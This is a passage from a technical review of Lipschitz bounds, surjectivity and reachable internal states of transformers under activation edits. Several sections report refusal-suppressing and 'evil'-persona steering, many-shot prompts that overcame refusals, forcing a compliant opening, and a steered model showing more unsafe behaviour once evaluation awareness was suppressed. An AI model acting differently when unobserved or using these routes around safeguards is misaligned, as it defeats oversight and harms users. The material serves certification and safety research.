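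Normalization rescues ordinary attention, because it keeps every input in a ball of some radius $R$. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved that attention is Lipschitz on bounded domains like this one. Castin and colleagues later worked out how the constant depends on the length of the text. For one head with a causal mask,

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

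Reported values of a quantity no larger than $\|A\|R^2$ are roughly 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. With $\|A\|R^2=100$ and $\|W_V\|=1$, the sensitivity bound is about 5,500 for 1,000 tokens and 55,000 for 100,000 tokens.

The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from counting the changes at all positions together. Suppose every position gives most of its attention to the same token. Moving that token by $\delta$ moves all $n$ outputs by about $W_V\delta$, and $n$ equal changes, stacked into one long vector, have $\sqrt n$ times the length of one. If we instead look at the largest change at any single position, and the edit moves each input by at most $\|\delta\|$, the length of the text drops out. Bounding the three terms in Castin and colleagues' derivative gives a constant of at most

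$$\|W_V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2),$$

or 201 with the same numbers. This is the better bound for steering that adds one vector everywhere, though 201 is still a large factor for one head.

Castin and colleagues also measured the constant on real text, computing how strongly individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 could amplify a small change at each input. The inputs were passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. They also built inputs from vectors about as long as real ones, with one vector in one place and all the others together in another. On these inputs the constant grew as $\sqrt n$.

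At 100,000 tokens, $\sqrt n$ is about 18 times $n^{1/4}$, but the measurements stopped at 100 tokens, so using $n^{1/4}$ at that length is a guess. It may be a poor one, since the constant for pretrained GPT-2 could grow even faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts also had longer vectors after normalization. This growth doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. The adversarial inputs are vectors placed directly in front of an attention layer, and nobody showed that any text produces them. This matters less for a guarantee about activation edits than for one about prompts.

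Edits to the KV cache can bypass the bounded ball, just as they could bypass the range limits. An operator who writes keys and values with very large norms into the cache recreates the one-dimensional example with a large $R$, and tiny changes to a later query can then change the output a lot.

### Normalization near zero

Normalization has a sensitivity of its own. Written with its small constant $\varepsilon$, RMSNorm is

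$$N(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Before the gains are applied, normalization multiplies a small change perpendicular to $x$ by $1/s$ and a small change along $x$ by $\varepsilon/s^3$. The second factor is almost zero when $x$ has an ordinary size, because normalization discards length. With the gains included, the local constant is therefore at most $\max_k|\gamma_k|/s$. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves the same bound for LayerNorm, with the variance of the coordinates in place of their mean square.

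With gains of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$:

| Root mean square of the coordinates | Local constant |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0 | 316 |

When the residual stream vector is long, the branches are less sensitive because normalization shrinks any small change before it reaches them. The last row is the global constant, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. A proof that covers every possible edit has to use this constant, because some edits cancel the state almost exactly. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) avoids it in one version of its argument by assuming that the input to each normalization layer stays away from zero. This assumption can be checked for an edit of limited length. For example, if the state has length 100 and the edit has length at most 20, their sum has length at least 80.

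The global constant also depends on where the code adds $\varepsilon$. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds it to the sum of squares instead of the mean, which multiplies the constant by $\sqrt d$. For $d=4096$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the constant is about 20,000 instead of 316.

### Multiplying the layers

When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. The residual connection adds a copy of the input, so if a branch $h$ has constant $L$, then $x+h(x)$ has constant at most $1+L$, a rule that *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses for transformer layers. For 32 residual layers in a row:

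$$L=2:\quad 3^{32}\approx1.9\times10^{15},\qquad\qquad L=0.05:\quad 1.05^{32}\approx4.8.$$

A model with 32 blocks has 64 branches, which squares these numbers, to about $3\times10^{30}$ and 23.

For a classifier, the constant translates into a radius within which the top choice can't change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula for a network whose output scores have constant $L$:

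$$\text{certified radius}=\frac{\text{gap between the top two scores}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ appears because an edit closes the gap fastest by lowering one score and raising the other equally. The same formula applies to a language model's next token if $L$ covers the whole path from the edit to the logits. A gap of 5 gives a radius of 0.74 for $L=4.8$, and $2\times10^{-15}$ for $L=1.9\times10^{15}$. The second radius is far smaller than the rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic that models commonly use. Dividing all logits by 100 would shrink both $L$ and the gap by a factor of 100, so the model would be no more robust.

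Real weights are unlikely to give a bound near 0.05 per branch. The attention head above has a constant of 201. If the residual stream's coordinates have a root mean square of 10, normalization contributes a factor of 0.1, so the branch has a constant of about 20, and 32 such layers give $21^{32}\approx2\times10^{42}$. At an unedited position, the limit from the branch bounds is smaller than the limit from this product for any edit of practical size.

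Scaling down the branches prevents this growth. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on distilling generative models, multiplies each branch in a small transformer with $B$ blocks by $1/B$ at the start of training. If each layer's branch has constant $L$ before scaling, $B$ layers give $(1+L/B)^B$, which never exceeds $e^L$. With $L=2$ and 32 layers, the product is about 7. But the scales are learned, so this bound is guaranteed only before training.

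### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves a general rule for how changes made in several blocks accumulate. Let $B_i$ be the original blocks and $\hat B_i$ their replacements, which could be approximations or edited versions. Suppose that $\|\hat B_i(x)-B_i(x)\|\le\varepsilon_i$ for every $x$ and that both versions have Lipschitz constant $L_i$. Then the complete models $F$ and $\hat F$ satisfy

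$$\|\hat F(x)-F(x)\|\le\sum_i\varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}L_j.$$

Each block multiplies the incoming difference by at most $L_i$ and adds at most $\varepsilon_i$. If the edited and unedited runs start from the same input, applying this bound through all $n$ blocks limits the final difference to $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j$. For an edit in block $k$ alone, only the term $\varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j$ remains.

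Andric verified this argument with the proof checker Lean, so the theorem follows from its two hypotheses, but neither has been proved for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The $\varepsilon_i$ are the largest errors on ten short prompts with 251 tokens in total, whereas the theorem requires a bound for every input. Andric assumes the Lipschitz property and supports it with partial calculations. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, the paper combines attention constants computed from the weights with MLP constants that a verification tool proved only inside a ball of radius 1. The resulting block constants range from about 160,000 to 600,000.

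The replacements matched the originals closely, but they were copies of the original weights run by a different program, so the errors were numerical differences between the two programs. In GPT-2 small, the mean error was about $2\times10^{-7}$ on two prompts. Replacing every block of TinyLlama changed its perplexity of about 253 by 0.00006. Replacements for three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B also met the paper's accuracy thresholds. The experiment shows that the measuring and record-keeping work, but it doesn't test whether a simplified block can stand in for a real one.

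If every $L_i$ is at most 1, the theorem bounds the total error by the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. TinyLlama doesn't seem to meet this condition. The errors listed for the five blocks average 0.017, so the errors of 22 similar blocks would add up to about 0.4, but the largest deviation Andric observed in the stitched model was 2.13. Unless the unlisted blocks have much larger errors, some blocks must have amplified the errors they received.

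Andric also tested a real edit that scaled the output of TinyLlama's block-15 MLP to a third of its size. The largest change was 4.26 at that block and 42.23 at the end, an amplification of about 10 over six later blocks. If each of those blocks had a constant of 200,000, the theorem would allow an amplification of $6\times10^{31}$. After the edit, a keyword-based classifier counted refusals on 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and the model still answered all 12 benign ones.

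### Training with the bound built in

A small constant is easier to get by training for it than by analysing a finished model. Newhouse and colleagues, whose 145-million-parameter transformer without normalization layers came up earlier, changed the architecture so that each part has a computable constant. They replaced $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$ with a weighted average,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

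where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block has constant 1, so does the average. They also divided attention scores by the number of key coordinates instead of its square root, and after every training step they limited the norms of the weight matrices.

They trained several versions at this size. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly on web text:

| Model | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
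|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| Constrained | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% |

The models in the three middle rows enforced the limit in different ways. The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as many tokens, 2.8 billion instead of 0.7 billion.

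With a norm limit of 1, no activation has a root mean square above 1, and the weighted average stops the growth through depth. Raising the limit to 8 raises each block's constant. It also lets activations grow, which makes attention more sensitive, and both effects compound through the layers. The table has no model with a bound between 10 and $10^{105}$, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose with a bound of, for example, 1,000.

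Transformers with small bounds can still predict fairly well on easier tasks. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline that may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers, each with about 45% accuracy, whose bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes to the image. The two also differed in their optimizer, so the comparison is weak evidence that smaller bounds generally go with greater robustness.

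An earlier design, LipsFormer, also replaces the standard parts with Lipschitz ones. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists the replacements, which include cosine-similarity attention and a normalization layer that subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread. In Newhouse and colleagues' comparison, LipsFormer reached 30.1% with a bound of $10^{130}$. They add that its official code may have no valid bound, because the code sets $\varepsilon$ to zero where it normalizes queries and keys.

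### Transformers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build a layer whose constant is 1 with respect to the position that does the reading, as long as the context stays fixed. Their attention layer subtracts the average instead of adding it:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j,\qquad p_j\propto\exp(x\cdot Ay_j),$$

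where the $y_j$ are the context vectors. The same matrix $A$ produces both scores and values, which an ordinary head doesn't require. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $I-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(Ay)$, with $I$ the identity matrix. This is the covariance that made ordinary attention so sensitive, but here it enters with a minus sign. If no $Ay_j$ is longer than $S$, its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $S^2$. For $\eta\le2/S^2$, the eigenvalues of the derivative then lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the layer never stretches a distance. Their MLP, $x-\tau W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ with $\tau\le2/\|W\|^2$, works the same way. Any number of these layers in a row still has a constant of at most 1.

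Furuya and colleagues prove that, despite their restricted design, these transformers can approximate a broad class of functions that output a single number. On a bounded domain, the class includes every such function that is 1-Lipschitz in the reading position and Lipschitz in the context. The approximation can reach any accuracy, with no dependence on the number of tokens.

For activation edits, the guarantee is narrower than the name suggests, because the constant of 1 covers only a change to the reading vector. An edit to the context has a finite constant that depends on the domain and the depth, and in an ordinary language model the edited position is part of its own context. The theorem also concerns what some choice of weights can represent, not what training finds. A language model needs one output for each vocabulary token, and Brau and colleagues write in October 2026 that they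 know of no such approximation result for functions with several outputs. The theorem also does not establish whether good next-token prediction is possible with a small constant and useful gaps between the logits. Newhouse and colleagues' table is more direct evidence on that question, and it is discouraging so far.

### Loose proofs and sensitive networks

A bound of $10^{264}$ could mean that the network is extremely sensitive or that the bound is extremely loose, and multiplying constants doesn't show which. For example, the product rule gives the same bound of $2^{32}$ for any network of 32 residual layers $x + h(x)$ in which each branch $h$ has constant 1. If $h(x)=x$, each layer doubles its input, and an edit does grow by a factor of $2^{32}$, about 4 billion. If $h(x)=-x$, each layer outputs zero, and an edit has no effect.

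The rule loses information in other ways too. It takes each layer's constant at that layer's own worst input, and there may be no input that is worst for all layers. One layer's worst input may be a residual stream near zero, while the next layer's is a stream with widely separated tokens. Also, the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

Showing that a network is sensitive requires a pair of nearby inputs with distant outputs, which proves a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues give an example with ResNet-56, an image classifier. On one image, the gap between the top two scores was 10.2, and a change of length about 0.07 reduced it to zero. By the radius formula, the network's constant is at least about 100. No proof can give an upper bound below that, and only a different network or a smaller region could give a larger radius.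 On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 failed.

For TinyLlama, the lower bound is Andric's amplification of about 10, which is rough because it divides one maximum by another. The product of block constants is some 30 orders of magnitude larger. Most of that gap is probably because the product is a loose bound, since the blocks' proved constants are far from the measured growth of about 1.5 per block. But Andric tested one edit and did not search for the direction that the later blocks amplify most, so the true constant could be well above 10. Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks. A tighter method has to analyse layers together within a limited region, as bound propagation does for a specific edit.

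Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the guarantee false rather than just loose. Software usually estimates a matrix's largest stretching factor by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping early underestimates $L$ and makes the certified radius too large. An error of 1% per layer compounds to a factor of about 1.4 after 32 layers. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

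According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer yet has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

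## Which internal states an edit or an input can reach

Sensitivity bounds limit how far an edit of a given size can move a state. But in an ordinary pre-norm model, an operator who can choose an edit of any size can produce any state at the edited position, because every branch after the edit is bounded.

### The surjectivity theorem

Jiang and Haghtalab consider one branch added to the residual stream,

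$$g(x)=x+f(N(x)),$$

where $f$ is any continuous function. They prove that for every target $y$ there is an input $x$ with $g(x)=y$.

Normalization keeps the input of $f$ in a closed ball, so $\|f(N(x))\|\le M$ for every $x$. Fix a target $y$ and define

$$F(x)=y-f(N(x)).$$

If some $x^*$ satisfies $F(x^*)=x^*$, then $x^*+f(N(x^*))=y$, so $x^*$ is the input we want. Let $R=\|y\|+M$. The length of $F(x)$ never exceeds $R$, so $F$ maps the closed ball of radius $R$ into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a closed ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, so $x^*$ exists. In one dimension the ball is an interval, and the theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous curve starting on or above the diagonal and ending on or below it must meet it.

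The proof requires $M$ to be finite. Without normalization, the branch could be $f(x)=-x$, which would cancel the stream completely and make $g$ output zero for every input. A branch bounded by $M$ can't cancel $x$ as $x$ grows, so an edit can reach every state. The same bound also limits how strongly later layers respond to an edit.

As a numerical example, let the stream have one coordinate, with $N(x)=x/\sqrt{x^2+10^{-6}}$ and the branch $f(u)=3u$, so $M=3$. For the target 10, $F(x)=10-3N(x)$ always lies between 7 and 13. On the interval from $-13$ to 13, $F$ starts above the diagonal, ends below it and crosses it at $x=7$, where the branch adds 3 to reach 10. For the target 1, the input is about 0.00035. At that input $N(x)$ is one third, so the branch contributes 1 instead of 3.

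The second target is reachable only because of the small constant in the denominator. Without it, $N(x)$ would jump from $-1$ to 1 at zero, $g$ would jump from $-3$ to 3, and no input would give 1. Jiang and Haghtalab omit the constant for simplicity and say this doesn't change their proofs, but Brouwer's theorem requires continuity. Real implementations include the constant, so their theorem holds for them. The theorem may still be hard to use, since at $x=0.00035$ an error of 0.0001 in the input changes the output by about 0.25.

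### What the theorem covers

A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of any number of blocks. It also extends to whole sequences, so an operator who chooses the input vector at every position can produce any sequence of output vectors. It holds for every setting of the weights, trained or not. With all weights at zero, for example, each block copies its input, and copying is surjective. The result also holds with RMSNorm or Dynamic Tanh in place of LayerNorm. The theorem doesn't cover mixture-of-experts layers because they aren't continuous.

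The most useful version for activation edits concerns a single position. In a causal model, earlier positions don't depend on the edited one, so everything the later layers add at the edited position is a continuous, bounded function of its edited state, and the same proof applies. An operator who can add any vector to one position's stream can therefore give that position any final state, whatever the prompt. However, the final states of unedited positions can move by at most $2\sum M_b$.

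The theorem doesn't guarantee that the required input looks normal. Since $x^*=y-f(N(x^*))$, the input satisfies $\|x^*\|\le\|y\|+M$ for one branch and $\|x^*\|\le\|y\|+\sum M_b$ for a stack, but the guaranteed values of $M$ in earlier examples ran into the thousands. The theorem also doesn't give an efficient way to find the input.

Softmax attention by itself, without the residual connection, isn't surjective for all typical weights. Take two positions with inputs $a_1$ and $a_2$, one coordinate each, a value matrix equal to 1, and scores equal to minus the product of the two inputs. The first output is $a_1$. If we want it to be 1, the second output is

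$$b_2=\frac{e^{-a_2}\cdot 1+e^{-a_2^2}\,a_2}{e^{-a_2}+e^{-a_2^2}}.$$

Making $a_2$ large doesn't help, because its weight shrinks much faster than its value grows. Whatever $a_2$ is, $b_2$ stays between about 0.47 and 1.17, so no input gives the outputs 1 and 2. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this happens for a set of weights with positive volume. Two-layer ReLU MLPs can also have outputs that no input produces. If all the weights into one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate has a minimum. The residual connection removes both obstacles.

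### The GPT-2 demonstration

Jiang and Haghtalab also looked for such inputs in GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. For each position in turn, they ran 200 steps of gradient descent on the input vector to make the model's output there decode to the desired token. This took about 10 seconds per token on one A100 GPU and worked for all 45 targets. GPT-2 can't have seen the news sentences in training, so Jiang and Haghtalab warn that a model's output doesn't prove it memorized a text if someone chose the inputs freely.

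The search supplied a new vector at every position, whereas in ordinary generation the model's next input is the token it just produced. The search also only had to make the right token rank first, which is much easier than matching a whole internal state.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that surjective models are vulnerable to jailbreaks in principle, though they add that the theorems don't directly apply to attacks with ordinary prompts. For language models, the conclusion seems weaker than it sounds, because the identity function is also surjective, and an attacker who already has the harmful text gains nothing by making a model repeat it. Jiang and Haghtalab answer that forcing only an opening, such as an agreement to help, can lead the model to supply the rest. That is fair, but whether the model does so depends on its training, not on surjectivity.

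The result matters more where inputs are continuous. One common design of robot controller is a transformer that receives observations and its own earlier actions. The paper proves that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observation vectors makes such a controller produce it. An attacker may well know which movement would do damage, but the proof allows observation vectors of any size, and a real camera may be unable to deliver the ones needed.

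### Why steered states match no prompt

A user who can only type prompts can reach far fewer internal states than someone who can edit activations. Prompts form a discrete set, so the states they produce are isolated points. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely moves a state to a point that no prompt can produce.

Their proof builds on a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and the theorem says that different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state of a model with weights $\theta$, and consider

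$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

With smooth activation functions such as GELU, $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts makes $h$ nonzero and so rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off all the layers separates them. If they differ earlier, one attention head that attends to the first difference is enough. Random initial weights therefore almost surely separate every pair of prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after a finite number of gradient descent steps.

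A search for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, found no two with the same last-token state in any model or layer tested. A second search appended every possible token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and again none had identical states.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a steered state and a natural one. They prove three results:

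- A random steering vector almost surely produces a state that matches no prompt.
- So does a steering vector computed in the usual way from two sets of prompts, provided that each set has at least two prompts and that the prompts vary in length and wording.
- An adversary can choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the next position then almost surely fails to match.

The condition on the sets is needed because, if each set held a single prompt, the steering vector would be exactly the difference between two natural states, and adding it to one of those states would give the other.

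These theorems assume exact real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of injectivity from hidden states to next-token distributions, but also notes that real models use finite-precision numbers. With 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, at most about $10^{19{,}728}$ states exist. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once they are about 3,900 tokens long, so in a long-context model some prompts must share a last-token state. Nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance, but injectivity can't hold exactly in such a model.

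### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested steering on three chat models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used ten prompts for a vector that suppresses refusal and ten for a vector that induces an "evil" persona.

Mishra and colleagues first searched with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its states. SipIt tries every vocabulary token at the first position until one produces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on every steered state. When Mishra and colleagues instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and running the model on it gave the unsteered answer.

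The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so trying every token in the vocabulary is a complete search. No token matched the steered state there, so no prompt can reproduce the steered states from the first position onwards, up to numerical tolerance. This doesn't rule out a longer prompt that produces a matching state at some later position.

In the second search, the researchers tried longer prompts, with 1 to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the test question. They compared the resulting states with the steered ones at the same words. In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples often overcame refusal, but the states moved further from the steered states as the number of examples grew. The closest match came with no examples. An automatic prompt optimizer didn't find a match either. In another test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct followed an instruction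 to copy a steered answer word for word, but its states at those words still differed from the steered ones.

These searches cover a tiny part of the space of prompts, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, and the case against an exact match rests on the theorem. But an exact match is a very strict standard. Even adding $10^{-9}$ to one coordinate takes a state off the set that prompts can reach, and nobody would expect that to change the text. The theorem therefore can't support their stronger statement that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Their own experiments are evidence against that statement, since a long prompt also overcame the model's refusals and a copying instruction reproduced the steered text exactly.

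A guaranteed distance between steered states and all natural ones would matter more, but they leave that to future work. The branch bounds give such a distance for very strong edits. A natural state differs from its token's input embedding only by what the branches have added. If embeddings have length at most 10 and the branches up to some layer can add at most 1,000, no prompt produces a state longer than 1,010 at that layer. A steered state of length 2,000 is at least 990 away from every natural state there, and rounding can't close that gap. At the strengths people normally use, the bound probably can't show that steered states differ from natural ones.

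Some evidence suggests that steering and prompting also differ in practice at ordinary steering strengths. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods don't faithfully reproduce the activation shifts that prompts cause. Choosing a separate strength for each token narrowed the gap and improved steering. For more complex instructions, shifts along a single direction weren't enough, and prompting still worked better.

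### How both results can be true

The two theorems answer the same question for different sets of allowed inputs. For the final residual stream at one position of a pre-norm model:

| What someone may choose | Final states they can produce there |
|---|---|
| Any vector added at this position | every state |
| One direction $v$ with any strength $\alpha$ | a curve |
| Any vectors added at earlier positions only | only states within $2\sum M_b$ of the unedited one |
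| Any prompt | isolated points, each within $\sum M_b$ of an input embedding |

The second row describes ordinary steering, which uses a fixed vector and one adjustable number. It can produce almost none of the states that the surjectivity theorem shows are reachable, but it is often enough to switch off refusals.

Many different internal states can lead to the same text. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write at most $V^t$ different texts of $t$ tokens, even if an operator can steer it with any vector. An edit can therefore easily lead to a text that some prompt also produces, even if no prompt produces the edited state.

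Safety results from prompts therefore don't automatically carry over to an edited model. Mishra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behaviour, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. An operator who deploys a steered model should repeat the safety tests with the edit switched on. Conversely, removing refusals with a steering vector doesn't prove that a user could remove them with a prompt, and the 8% isn't an estimate of how often the unsteered model misbehaves. Non-surjectivity doesn't protect models that only accept text, though, since prompts can produce the same behaviour through different internal states.

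### Estimating reachable sets from samples

GenCtrl, the toolkit by Cheng and colleagues, finds which outputs occur in practice by running the model many times. The user picks a measurable property of the output, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, and divides its range into $N$ bins. GenCtrl then draws $m$ inputs from a chosen distribution, runs the model on each and records which bins the outputs fall in.

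The guarantee has a short proof. If a bin has probability at least $p$, all $m$ independent samples miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of up to $N$ such bins is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$m\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)},$$

and at least $N$ samples in any case. For 100 bins and $p=\delta=0.05$, that is 149 samples. Nothing in the proof depends on the model's architecture, so it also covers mixture-of-experts models and any kind of edit.

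The result so far holds for one starting prompt. To find outputs that are reachable from most starting prompts, GenCtrl samples several prompts and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of prompts. With 57 prompts and a 5% chance of error for each, the combined guarantee would have only about 5% confidence ($0.95^{57}\approx5\%$). Lowering the chance of error to 0.1% per prompt raises this to about 94%, but requires 225 samples per prompt instead of 149, or nearly 13,000 runs in total.

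Cheng and colleagues tested prompts, not activation edits. They asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for texts of a given formality and told the models after each attempt how far off they were. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the three covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The models' ranking changed with the task. When asked for a certain average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B only 7%. When asked for an even or odd number, Qwen3-4B succeeded completely and Gemma3-4B did not.

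Knowing that a model can produce a particular output is little help to an operator who needs it, because the model may not produce it on request. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the level requested.

Calling an empty bin "unreachable" also overstates the evidence. Gemma3-4B can surely write both even and odd numbers for some prompts, but in the experiment it didn't do so reliably from the sampled starting points with the templates used. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees don't transfer to other input distributions.

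For safety, they suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. This keeps $N$ small, so the number of samples needed depends mainly on $p$. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe output is below one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples, none of them unsafe. To apply the method to steering, an operator would also have to decide how to sample strengths, layers and prompts.

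## Proving what one particular edit does

Testing on a sample of inputs can always miss failures too rare to appear in it. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs rules out failures in that region, but general bounds are usually too loose to provide such a proof because they must hold for every edit and every input. A computer can often prove more about one model, one edit at one strength, and one region of inputs.

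### Two ways to check every input in a region

Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and three ReLU neurons. It has skill A wherever

$$g_A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.6$$

is positive. Before any edit the skill is present everywhere, because the first neuron contributes at least 1 and the other two together contribute at least 0. The edit sets the first neuron to zero. We want to know whether this removes the skill for every $x$ in the region.

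An exact solver goes through the combinations of on and off states for the remaining neurons. The network is linear within each combination, so its maximum there is easy to find.

| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | Inputs | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-1\le x\le0$ | $-0.6$ | $-0.6$ |
| on | off | $0\le x\le0.5$ | $x-0.6$ | $-0.1$ |
| on | on | $0.5\le x\le1$ | $0.4-x$ | $-0.1$ |
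| off | on | none | | |

The output is never positive, so the edit has removed the skill on the whole region. However, $n$ neurons can give $2^n$ cases to check. Solvers discard many of them early, but the amount of computation can still grow exponentially.

Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by passing bounds through the network, and its simplest version uses intervals. Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is at least 0, so the output is at most $1-0-0.6=0.4$. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the first ReLU's value at $x=1$ with the second's value at some $x\le0.5$.

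CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of $x$ by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. On this region,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)\ge a\,(x-0.5)\quad\text{for any } a\in[0,1].$$

The best choice is $a=\tfrac14$, which cancels $x$ and bounds the output by $0.75-0.6=0.15$. This bound is tighter, but it still fails to prove the claim, which is true. Bound propagation is sound, meaning that it never proves a false claim, but it is incomplete.

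Splitting the region at $x=0$ tightens the bound. On the left half, both neurons are off. On the right half, the first neuron is exactly $x$, and $a=\tfrac12$ gives the bound $-0.1$, which proves the claim. Splitting also brings back some of the cases, so the tighter bound takes longer to compute.

### What softmax and normalization change

The exact solver that Uddin and colleagues use handles only linear arithmetic with if-then cases. That is enough for ReLU but not for softmax, which needs exponentials, or for normalization, since both divide by a number that depends on the input. Bound propagation can handle these operations because it needs only a linear upper and lower bound on each one. For the exponential, a chord gives the upper bound and a tangent gives the lower.

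*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that an algorithm can efficiently compute the exact worst case for a single head with a fixed query, so the exponential is not the main difficulty. On GPT-2 small, the computation took a median of 0.13 seconds. This case matters for edits at earlier positions because, in the layer right after such an edit, the reading position still has its original query.

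The problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query varies as well as the keys and each coordinate varies within its own interval. Once the score can vary by a little over 1, no efficient algorithm can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The problem is hard because it involves multiplying a varying query by a varying key.

LayerNorm also loosens the bounds because it computes a variance, which is an average of squares over the coordinates. A method that bounds each square separately allows all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small to move by $\rho$ at once, but a perturbation of length $\rho$ can move at most one coordinate that far. Ataei shows that this method overestimates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of 767.

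### Certified edits

Uddin and colleagues certify that the edit removes skill A and that it preserves a second skill, B. Preserving B means its output stays positive where B should fire and at or below zero where it should not. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof still succeeds after the region is widened by $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, and they find it by bisection. They express steering as a change to the network's biases, so the same prover can handle it.

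| Network | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius (before edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 16 neurons, separate skills | exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
| 2 inputs, 16 neurons, entangled skills | exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0961 (0.0961) |
| 3 inputs, two hidden layers | exact | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Threshold-gate transformer, 8 wide | exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
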